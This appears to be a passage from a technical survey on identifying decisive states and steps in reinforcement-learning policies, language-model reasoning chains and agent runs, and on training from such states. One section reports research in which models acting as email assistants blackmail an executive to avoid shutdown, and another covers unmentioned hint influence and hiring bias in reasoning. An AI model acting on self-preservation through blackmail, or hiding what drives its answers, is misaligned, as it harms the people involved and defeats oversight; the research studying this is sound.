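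η(old mask) ≤ η(new mask) ≤ 2η(original policy) − η(old mask)

If the original policy earns a reward of 0.8 and the masked policy earns 0.5, the next update must keep the masked policy's reward between 0.5 and 1.1, so the difference between the two cannot grow. The practical algorithm only approximates this rule, but the difference shrank steadily in training.

The ten games ranged from CartPole, Pong and Tic-Tac-Toe to the card game DouDizhu and the strategy game StarCraft II. The mask changed the policy's return by 5.17% on average and by at most 14.98%, in DouDizhu. A small change means little unless the mask also replaces many actions. CartPole, with a change of 0.00%, was one of the games in which training did not reward the mask for replacing actions.

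The rankings look sensible. In a game of StarCraft II that the policy won, StateMask gave high importance to the first few steps, when the policy set up its economy and army. It gave low importance to the last steps, when the opponent had no army left and the policy's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without any orders.

### Predicting the result from recordings

Some methods need only recordings of finished runs. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict a run's final reward from its states and actions. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, first summarises each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then links related steps within a run and across runs. Finally, the model predicts the reward as a weighted sum of the outputs for each step, and the weights show how important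 the steps are.

In the main version of EDGE, each weight belongs to a time step, so step 50 has the same weight in every game. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues look for the steps most closely correlated with the highly weighted ones.

But a step can predict the result even if the action taken there didn't cause it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the paddle missed the ball. The ball may already have been out of reach by then.

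Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use only video and the return, without any record of the actions. Their Deep State Identifier has two parts: a predictor, which estimates the return from a video, and a detector, which gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. They train the detector to meet three conditions:

- The predictor can still work out the return from the frames with high weights.
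- Few frames have high weights.
- The predictor cannot work out the return from the frames that are left.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the policy must fetch a key and open a locked door. They compared the detector's choices with states that people had marked as critical. The F1 score, which penalises both missed states and false alarms, was 80.3%, compared with 69.0% for a detector trained on the first condition alone. The detector also gave more weight to opening a door with the key in hand (0.81) than without it (0.67).

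Hiding a frame from a predictor doesn't change what happens in the game, so Liu and colleagues also disturbed the policy's actions in Pong. Doing this in the 30 states with the highest weights lowered the win rate by 78 percentage points, compared with 55 points for 30 random states. The detector transferred poorly to policies trained from other random seeds, where disturbing the states it chose lowered the win rate by only 31 points, compared with 63 for random states. Training the detector on videos of several policies increased the 31-point drop to 85 points.

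Liu and colleagues also used the method to look for states that distinguish two policies, by training the predictor to recognise which policy had produced a video. Both policies reached the goal, but one always entered a wrong room after picking up the key. The detector gave the highest weights to the frames inside that room. A person would need to see those frames to understand how the policies differ, even though they don't determine whether the policy succeeds.

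### The fidelity test

Guo and colleagues also introduced the *fidelity test*, which checks an importance ranking by intervention. Cheng and colleagues used it to compare StateMask with other methods:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded run and take the top K percent.
2. Find the longest unbroken stretch of steps among them.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of this stretch, take random actions until it ends, and let the policy finish the game.
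4. Compare the final reward with the original one.

If the stretch has length l in a run of length L, and the reward changes by d out of a possible d_max, the score is:

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

Suppose random actions in a 10-step stretch of a 200-step run change the reward by half the possible amount. The score is log(0.5) − log(0.05) = 2.3. A single step gets the same score if it changes the reward by only 5% of the possible amount, and gets 1.6 if it changes the reward by 2.5%. A ranking can therefore score well by picking out isolated steps with small effects. The test also ignores every high-ranked step outside the longest stretch, and Guo and colleagues suggest testing several stretches instead.

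Cheng and colleagues set K to 10, 20, 30 and 40 and tested 500 runs per game. StateMask scored higher than EDGE, the lazy gap and a method they call value-max in all ten games. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which fits their view that EDGE struggles with long runs.

The comparison favours StateMask in two ways. Value-max ranks states by state value, which does not show whether a state is critical. Cheng and colleagues attribute this method to Huang and colleagues and to Amir and Amir, but both groups used value gaps. The lazy gap is a fairer baseline, though in several games Cheng and colleagues had to approximate the action values it needs.

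StateMask's other advantage is that the test closely resembles its training. The mask learns where random actions leave the return unchanged, and the test then checks whether random actions change the reward everywhere else. None of the other methods learned from the effects of random actions. The high scores show that the mask has learned its task, but it would take a different kind of test to show that the states it picks are important in any broader sense.

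*Patching* comes closer to such a test. Cheng and colleagues used each method to find the most important stretch of a run, then trained the policy further from the start of that stretch. The table gives the resulting percentage-point gains in win rate. The weaker policies were half-trained, except in Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shootout, where Cheng and colleagues used the least successful of three available policies.

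| Game | Strong policy, StateMask | Strong policy, best other method | Weaker policy, StateMask | Weaker policy, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 1.4 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Connect 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| Breakthrough | not tested | not tested | 69.0 | 68.8 |

StateMask came first every time, but usually by a small margin. The strong policies had little room to improve. The weaker ones gained a lot with every method, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the extra training. The results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen starting points, which would show how much the choice of states adds.

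Grushin and colleagues also object that tests of this kind examine only the top-ranked steps, so they cannot reveal an important step ranked at the bottom. Measuring true criticality across the whole range of scores can reveal such steps.

### Effects that cancel, second chances and systematic errors

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can miss important states whose effects cancel out. Suppose a policy acts well in one state and badly in another. Random actions in the first state lower its average return by 0.3 points per game, and random actions in the second raise it by 0.3. Replacing both actions leaves the average return unchanged, so StateMask may classify both states as unimportant. This can happen even if the two states occur in different games, because the objective compares averages over many games. True criticality avoids this problem by measuring each moment separately.

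Measuring states separately can understate their importance when the policy gets a second chance. Suppose a car can reach its destination by either of two motorway exits. If it misses one it can take the other, so each choice looks unimportant, although missing both would make the trip fail. StateMask can replace the action at one exit but not at both, so it may flag only one of two equally important states. The random replacements of Pouget and colleagues handle this case better because they sometimes affect the second exit too. If the default action, driving on, replaces the policy's choice in 20% of states, a car that passes the first exit has an 80% chance of taking the second, so taking the first raises the chance of arriving from 80% to 100%.

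McNamee and Chockler leave such combinations of decisions to future work. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) groups states by analyzing their covariance and scores each group as a whole. It argues that this describes importance more accurately than scoring states one at a time.

A more basic problem is that random actions tend to cancel out, while a policy's mistakes can all be in the same direction. If up, down and stay are equally likely in Pong and each move covers the same distance, 16 random moves typically leave the paddle about three moves from where it started. A policy that misjudged the ball's direction would move the paddle 16 moves the wrong way. True criticality can therefore be low at a moment when a systematic error would lose the point.

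In other tasks, random actions do far more damage than the policy's own errors would. Random steering would make nearly every moment of a drive look critical, even on the empty, straight road from earlier. Random tokens would turn a language model's answer into gibberish, a kind of mistake that a trained model almost never makes.

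## Finding the deciding steps in a language model's reasoning

Random tokens make poor replacements, but a language model can generate better ones. A researcher can cut off its text at some point and sample many continuations from there, each of which the model might have written. Restoring an earlier state is also easier than in a game, because the state is just the text so far.

Models trained to reason write a long *chain of thought* before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) split these chains into sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one chain that ended in a correct answer and one that didn't. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

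### Two measures of a sentence's importance

To measure the importance of a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues do the following:

1. Cut the text just before S, sample 100 continuations and record their final answers.
2. Cut the text just after S and do the same.
3. Compare the two sets of answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

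resampling importance = D_KL(p_before ‖ p_after) = Σₐ p_before(a) log [p_before(a) / p_after(a)]

The sum runs over all final answers a. Unlike the advantage, this measure also registers a shift from one wrong answer to another.

After a cut just before S, however, the model often writes S again in slightly different words. *Counterfactual importance* therefore uses only those continuations whose first sentence, T, differs in meaning from S:

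counterfactual importance = D_KL(p_before(a | T ≉ S) ‖ p_after(a))

A second network converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median in the data.

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and the model gets it right 60% of the time after writing S. When it restarts just before S, 80 of 100 continuations begin with a paraphrase of S and also succeed 60% of the time. The other 20 take a different approach and succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate is then 52%, and the resampling importance is only 0.013 (with natural logarithms) because the model would probably have taken the approach in S anyway. The counterfactual importance, which compares 20% with 60%, is 0.33 because the approach makes a big difference.

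Resampling importance thus has the same weakness as value gaps weighted by the policy's own probabilities. Counterfactual importance avoids this weakness because it is computed from the rare alternatives, but there may be few of them. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

### Plans and doubts matter more than calculations

Earlier researchers had estimated importance by interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately. Calculations scored highest by that measure. By counterfactual importance, the highest-scoring sentences were plans, such as "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", and expressions of doubt, including those where the model retracts an earlier step. Plans made up 15.5% of the sentences and doubts 14.0%. Calculations (32.7%) and recalled facts (20.1%) scored lower, probably because an earlier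 plan had already committed the model to them. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

One problem is to find how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model's initial reasoning led toward 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. The expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this change, because the model had changed its plan but had not yet calculated anything.

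Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. When a model writes a token, components called attention heads control how much it draws on each earlier token. For every head, they averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate on a few sentences. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis.

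Plans and doubts scored highest again, along with sentences in which the model checks its work. This measure needs no extra continuations, but it is a poor substitute for resampling. Its correlation with a sentence's measured effect on later sentences was only 0.22, and the checking sentences had low counterfactual importance. The receiver heads seem to matter somewhat for reasoning. Disabling the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, lowered its accuracy from 64% to 28%. Disabling 512 heads that were mostly others from the same layers lowered it to 37%.

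### Ideas that come back

If the model doesn't write a sentence at one point, it may write much the same thing a few lines later. The first sentence will then look unimportant, just as either motorway exit does when the car can take the other one. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, correct for this by removing the idea repeatedly:

1. Resample the text from the sentence onwards.
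2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the text at the new sentence and resample again.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears.

The number of rounds the idea survives is its *resilience*. Macar and colleagues then calculate what they call counterfactual++ importance, using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

counterfactual++ importance = D_KL(p_before(a | Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p_after(a))

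Here i is the position of the original sentence and Tⱼ is the sentence at position j in the new text. For a very resilient idea, the few continuations that remain may be ones the model almost never produces, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

### Do the reasons a model gives affect what it does?

Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. Their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which make self-preservation look like the motive.

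Macar and colleagues took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of plans. All kinds of sentence had scored about equally on counterfactual importance, the simpler measure that counterfactual++ corrects. The researchers conclude that the self-preservation statements work more like rationalisations than causes.

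This is good evidence that the models don't need to write such sentences to blackmail someone, but weaker evidence about the motive. That is because removing the sentence leaves the prompt unchanged, including the emails about the shutdown and the instruction to analyse what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive.

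They also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had little effect, as did sentences from other models or from the same model's other chains. Sentences the model itself had produced at the point of insertion worked much better, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the written reasoning has no influence. The advantage may depend on the task, though. On mathematics problems, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 32.3% of its own sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones.

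In a third experiment, a model decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a different gender and ethnicity. Macar and colleagues resampled each of many reasoning chains a few times and grouped similar sentences. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A method that ranks sentences by how well they predict the outcome would have placed it near the top.

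The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender in its reasoning, and no single sentence revealed the bias. But differences in which sentences it wrote statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black female and white male candidates, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

### Searching for single tokens

A sentence may hinge on one word. Microsoft's technical report on its Phi-4 model (2024) describes *pivotal token search*, which looks for tokens that sharply change the probability of a correct answer:

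|p(success | t₁ … tᵢ) − p(success | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)| ≥ threshold

Sampling continuations after every token would be slow, so the search compares the success rates at the start and end of a passage. If they differ by more than the threshold, it splits the passage in two and repeats the comparison on each half, until it reaches single tokens. In a text of 1,024 tokens where only one token matters, this takes about a dozen estimates instead of more than a thousand. The search can miss two pivotal tokens whose effects cancel out within one passage. Microsoft built training data from the tokens the search found, pairing a helpful next token with a harmful one for the same text.

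A more common shortcut is to pick out *forking tokens*, positions where the model is undecided about what to write next. But the model may only be hesitating between synonyms. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of "company" and "company's", and propose a check they call rollout-based forking token detection:

1. Take the five positions in an answer where the model was most undecided.
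2. At each position, substitute each of the three likeliest alternative tokens in turn.
3. Sample ten continuations for each substitute.
4. Count the position as a fork if, for at least one substitute, more than half of the continuations end in a different final answer.

Pang and colleagues used this on models that judge whether two figures in financial documents refer to the same fact. When training had begun with worked examples of the reasoning, the forks were often words relevant to the task, such as "different" and "annual". Without that first stage, they were more often general connectives such as "but" and "because".

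The check removes synonyms, but it doesn't test what happens when the original token stays. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer yes or no whatever the token is. A given substitute then has a 38% chance of producing at least six answers out of ten that differ from the original, and with three substitutes the position has a 76% chance of counting as a fork. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by also sampling continuations that keep the sentence. The check also misses any position where the model confidently writes the wrong token.

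### Which step made an agent fail?

When a long agent run fails, the question is usually which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the Who&When benchmark to study this. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The *decisive error* in each is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

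The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Accuracy has since improved. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces how steps depend on one another, found the exact step in 46.0% of runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of runs from a hand-built one. The best language model without such a method reached 38.8% and 18.9%, respectively.

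Higher scores on newer benchmarks can be misleading. The successor benchmark Who&When Pro creates failures by inserting an error into a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that the inserted text itself reveals where the error is. In runs from two agent systems, a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found the error 95% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 found it 58.8% of the time in runs from one of those systems.

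In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found a different shortcut in their own collection of customer-service runs. Always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach, and by convention the label marked the point where it stopped. Replay confirmed that a step had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). The others had no deciding step in this sense, because the agent could have recovered at any point.

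Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do without labels. A diagnosing model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action at the same step five times, as a placebo:

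causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo, replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, led to success 27.7% of the time, so a worthless diagnosis would have seemed useful if this rate had not been subtracted.

Across 62 failures, the 13 models tested scored between 32.3 and 51.3 percentage points. Grok 4.7 came first, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to name the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

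Finding the deciding step may be harder before the outcome is known. In a second test, models watched the same runs unfold and could replace one action just before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's score dropped to 30.6, seemingly in part because it tended to intervene too early. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests.

### Did the model decide there?

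Changing a step can change the outcome even if the model didn't make its decision at that step. In one of the shop runs, for example, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email. Replacing the email at step 43 raised the success rate from one in five to five in five, and making the agent look up an order at step 34 raised it from none in five to three in five. Both changes repaired the run, and Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not be at the step where the failure began.

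The same caution applies to sentences. In the invented example above, S had a high counterfactual importance because the answer depended on the approach, but the model already had an 80% chance of taking that approach before it wrote S. Resampling importance is the better guide to *when* an outcome becomes settled, because it is high only if the outcome was still open. Even when it is high, the model may have given two plans equal probability and picked one at random, in which case nothing in the text explains the choice.

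Sometimes no single sentence decides the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 chains in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of each chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

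Resampling can also test only what the model writes down. If a model works out its answer internally and then writes a justification, every sentence may look unimportant. Some recent models can do a lot with little written reasoning. In the tests by Canale and Soulis, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 40.6 with an average of 283 reasoning tokens per diagnosis and 45.2 with 3,385, a difference that could be due to chance. The runs it was diagnosing averaged more than 14,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, improved from 32.3 to 47.4 when it reasoned at much greater length. These reasoning tokens are also hidden from users, so outsiders cannot cut the reasoning and resample from it.

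Naagarajan and Streif provide more direct evidence that a transcript can leave things out. They tested ways to tell failed agent runs from successful ones, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based on the network's internal activity scored 0.787, compared with 0.551 for one based on the meaning of the text. A language model that judged the transcripts did no better than chance. But on another set of runs, in which GPT-4o played the customer, the text measure scored 0.805 and the internal measure 0.781, so the text measure's low score on the first set doesn't prove that the information was missing from the text.

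## Which states give a policy something to learn

As the Pong example showed, a state can decide the outcome even when the policy has nothing left to learn there. The mathematics of training shows when this happens, and when a policy with a lot to learn gets almost no training signal.

### What one state contributes to an update

Many training algorithms are forms of the *policy gradient* method. The policy gives each action a number called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so raising an action's logit makes the action more likely. The gradient measures how much the expected return would change with a small increase in each logit, and training then moves each logit in proportion. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, state the gradient for a policy with separate logits for every state:

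gradient for action a in state s = d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later visits discounted. A state contributes nothing if the policy never visits it or if every action the policy takes there has an advantage of zero.

Suppose a state offers two actions whose values differ by Δ, and the policy takes the better one with probability p. The state value is then (1 − p)Δ below the value of the better action, so that action has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ. Leaving out d(s) and the constant, the gradient on its logit is:

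p(1 − p)Δ

With a gap of 1, this is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The choice matters equally in both cases, but the state contributes about 25 times less to learning at p = 0.99.

The gradient is also 0.0099 at p = 0.01, when the policy has nearly everything to learn but rarely tries the action it would learn from. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. A policy that almost never takes the first action earns nearly one point less than the best policy, yet its gradient is close to zero.

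Real algorithms have to estimate the gradient from samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, samples a group of attempts at the same prompt. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero. In the two-action choice above, the better action always succeeds and the other always fails. Eight attempts at it all get the same reward less than 1% of the time at p = 0.5, but 92% of the time at p = 0.99 or 0.01.

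Dividing by the standard deviation makes small signals larger. *PivotRL* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley on training agents, proves for an idealised version of GRPO that the signal is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. With two actions, that is √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 to about 0.1 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.99. The signal therefore shrinks by a factor of about five, compared with about 25 without the division.

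A state is therefore trainable only if the reward differs between actions that the policy actually takes; a value gap alone is not enough. The formulas above treat every state separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters in all of them, so training in one state can also improve or damage behaviour in another.

### Early attempts to train on critical states

Researchers used critical states to speed up training before they distinguished critical states from trainable ones. A policy in training usually takes some random actions to discover better ones. The method in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* takes fewer random actions in the 10% of states where the action values vary most, choosing the best action known so far 95% of the time. The researchers allowed more random actions in other states to keep the comparison fair. In the cliff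 maze, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450 over 100 runs of each method.

Half the random moves in the gap between the cliffs end the episode, and the policy has to get through the gap to learn about the far side. So the gap mattered for learning largely because of the states beyond it. The method also raised returns in Breakout and in a simulated walking task. But varying the share of states treated as critical from 5% to 50% made no significant difference in those two tasks, which suggests that the exact choice of states mattered little there.

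In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) again restarted training from the states that StateMask picks out, and this time compared the results with restarts from randomly chosen states. They mixed these restarts with ordinary starts and gave the policy a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A driving policy's score rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with StateMask's states and to 11.7 with random ones. In a network-defence task, StateMask's states raised the score from −23.6 to −20.0, while random ones lowered it to −25.9. On three of four simulated robots, scores from the two kinds of restart differed by less than 1%.

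Restarting too often from critical states hurt performance. The group's older method, which restarts only from critical states and has no bonus, lowered the driving score to 7.6. The new method worked best when a quarter or half of the restarts used critical states. Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to filter out critical states that the policy has already mastered.

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) studied how the number of critical states affects the choice of training method. They compared behavioural cloning, which copies the actions in a fixed set of recordings, with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards. They call a state non-critical if a large set of actions is nearly as good as the best one. For example, many directions will do in a wide tunnel, but a narrow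 doorway requires a specific one.

A form of offline reinforcement learning provably does at least as well as cloning, up to constant factors, when any policy would spend only a small share of its time in critical states. With a discount factor of 0.99, that share is 1%. The proof assumes that the recordings cover every action in every state. The advantage comes from the *non-critical* states, where offline reinforcement learning quickly learns from the rewards that many actions are good enough, while cloning keeps imitating the exact mixture of actions in the data. The two methods do equally well in the critical states, so having few of them makes the rest of the task easier to learn but doesn't make the critical states themselves easier.

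### Differences due to the action and differences due to chance

If some attempts from a state succeed and others fail, there seems to be something to learn there. But the attempts may differ only because of what happened later. Rearranging the variance formula for value gaps separates the two sources of variation:

Var(R | s) = Varₐ[Q(s, a)] + Eₐ[Var(R | s, a)]

The first part comes from the choice of action, with each action now weighted by the probability the policy gives it. The second comes from chance events after that choice, including the policy's later choices. With two actions, the first part equals p(1 − p)Δ².

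Suppose a model picks one of two tools with equal probability, and one always leads to success and the other always to failure. The reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.25, all of it due to the action. Now suppose the two tools are equally good, but the task succeeds only if a server is running, which it is half the time. The variance is again 0.25, but all of it is due to chance. The mixture of successes and failures is the same in both cases, but in the second the expected gradient is zero, and each update pushes the model towards whichever tool happened to do better.

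Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in their early trial, in the group where the model correctly held back every time. The standard deviation of the rewards was 0.477, close to the maximum of 0.5. Some training systems discard groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, but that filter would have kept this group.

If training may change the policy in a state only slightly, up to a KL divergence of ε, the largest possible gain in expected reward is provably approximately √(2εV), where V is the variance due to the action. With ε = 0.01, this maximum is about 0.07 when the choice of tool decides the result and zero when the server does.

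Two states can have the same success rate and equally good best actions but different values of V. For example, four equally likely actions might have success rates of 0, 0, 1 and 1 in one state, and 0, ½, ½ and 1 in another. In both states, half of all attempts succeed and the best action always works. But V is 0.25 in the first state and 0.125 in the second, which lowers the possible gain from 0.07 to 0.05. Measuring V requires trying the same action more than once.

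### Critical-State RL

Chen and colleagues built their method, Critical-State RL, around this measurement. Although they use the word "critical", their definition describes trainable states. It relies on a *local reward*, which scores a single turn or its immediate consequences, and sets three conditions:

- The local reward captures everything about the action that affects the final result.
- The best action has a higher expected local reward than a reference policy achieves on average, by a chosen margin.
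- The expected local reward differs between the actions the policy takes.

The first condition rests on an argument about how the task works, and people also propose the candidate turns. Sampling tests the other two conditions. To measure the variance due to the action, Chen and colleagues use *nested sampling*:

1. Run the model up to the candidate turn and save the text.
2. Sample eight actions from there.
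3. Sample four continuations of each action and record the local rewards.
4. Compute the variance of the eight action averages, then subtract a quarter of the average variance among continuations of the same action.

The subtraction corrects for chance differences between averages. In the server example, averages of four attempts would have a variance of about 0.06 from chance alone, since the tools are equally good. In this design, sampling more actions helps more than sampling more continuations, because with only a few actions the estimate stays uncertain however many continuations one samples.

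Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model has to call software functions correctly. They used a Gemma model with its reasoning switched off. In the missing-function tasks described earlier, the tool arrives a turn late. In the missing-argument tasks, the tool is there but the user leaves out a necessary detail until the next turn, and the model typically errs by acting too early. Each task therefore has two candidate turns. The researchers measured both turns before training, then trained the model separately on each.

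| Task and trained turn | Variance due to action | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing function, after the tool appears (selected) | 0.0267 | 0.14 | 0.283 ± 0.015 |
| Missing function, before the tool appears | 0.0103 | 0.14 | 0.095 |
| Missing argument, before the detail arrives (selected) | 0.0361 | 0.435 | 0.473 ± 0.010 |
| Missing argument, after the detail arrives | 0.0000 | 0.435 | 0.445 |

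In both tasks, training on the higher-variance turn worked better. This is encouraging, but with only two candidates per task, guessing would have picked both correctly a quarter of the time. The figures for the selected turns average several training runs, but those for the alternatives are point estimates. Each evaluation used 200 items, so on missing-argument tasks the gain was about eight items, and the selected turn beat the alternative by about six. Chen and colleagues call the missing-argument result "directional"; the missing-function result is much stronger.

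The variance also didn't predict the size of the gain. Variance was highest for the missing-argument turn, which improved far less than the selected missing-function turn. Chen and colleagues say they tested only the choice of turn, not whether the size of the variance means anything.

The improvement depended on the local reward as well as on the choice of turn. In a control experiment on the missing-argument tasks, the researchers kept a single reward for the whole run and varied only which turns training updated. Accuracy stayed near its starting value whichever turns they chose.

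The right turn to train can depend on the model. For Nemotron, a larger model from NVIDIA, Chen and colleagues trained the turn *before* the missing tool appeared, and accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.452. Training this turn had hurt Gemma, which had little to improve there because it already avoided premature changes about 97% of the time in the early trial. Chen and colleagues didn't train Nemotron on the other turn for comparison, so this result isn't a second test of the selection method.

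### Demonstrations, failures and undecided states

*PivotRL* takes its candidate turns from recorded expert demonstrations. At each turn, the model to be trained samples several actions, and a checker scores each as acceptable or not. Training uses only the turns with mixed scores and a low average. Without this filter, most of the effort would be wasted, because on two benchmarks 71% of randomly chosen turns produced all successes or all failures.

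Filtering for states with mixed outcomes is safer here than in Chen and colleagues' early trial, because the checker scores only the current action, so later chance events don't affect the score. But an action the checker accepts may not affect whether the task succeeds.

PivotRL did better than imitation of the same demonstrations on three of four benchmarks. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where imitation reached 37.4% and PivotRL 32.7%. But imitation lowered scores on unrelated tests by nearly 10 points on average, while PivotRL left them almost unchanged. PivotRL reached the same accuracy on SWE-Bench as reinforcement learning on complete runs, with about a quarter as many sampled turns. NVIDIA has since used PivotRL in training Nemotron-3-Super.

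Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, start from an agent's failures instead:

1. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions.
2. A scoring model rates the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step is a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative above 0.65.
3. The original agent continues from each high-scoring alternative to the end of the task.
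4. If it succeeds, training makes that alternative more likely relative to the failed action.

The training data included only 16% of steps. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 49.5% on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and from 23% to 29% on 100 web-research tasks.

Because the alternatives come from a stronger model, this method can teach actions that the agent almost never takes, which contribute little to the policy gradient. When the successful alternatives came from the agent itself, accuracy on GAIA reached only 42.7%. The method's weakness is its check, because one successful continuation doesn't prove that the new action made the difference. The agent might also have succeeded by repeating the old one. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, replaying the agent's own action led to success 27.7% of the time. At that rate, five alternatives no better than the original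 action would produce at least one success 80% of the time.

*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching the web or a local database. The paper first measures how much the choice of action matters in 294 states from 70 questions. At each state, it samples different actions, then has the model finish by always choosing its most likely next token, which removes most of the later randomness. The reward hardly changed in more than half of the states, but its standard deviation was above 0.4 in about 10% of them. The choice of action mattered more when the agent was choosing a search query or a web page than when it was summarising what it had read or writing the answer.

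CARL branches most often from the states where the model is most undecided. It credits each action with the change in average reward that follows it, and it updates the model only on actions from states with at least two branches. With up to 32 actions per question, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CARL averaged an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 59.2 on seven sets of questions, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. CARL updated the model on 72% fewer actions than GRPO but generated 23% more, so it saved computation only in the updates.

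All three groups also tested their methods with a less careful choice of states. The CARL figures here come from a version limited to ten actions per question.

| Method | Test | Before training | Less careful choice | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PivotRL* | Customer-service tasks | 44.4 | 59.7 (unfiltered turns) | 63.8 |
| Li and colleagues | GAIA | 35.9 | 43.6 (alternatives not checked) | 49.5 |
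| Shen and colleagues | Seven question sets | 35.2 | 56.2 (random branching) | 58.4 |

Better selection of states added between two and six points, less than half of the total improvement in each case. How the training assigns credit can matter more. When Shen and colleagues kept their choice of states but gave every action the final reward of its run, the score fell to 52.9, below the 57.0 that GRPO reached by training on everything.

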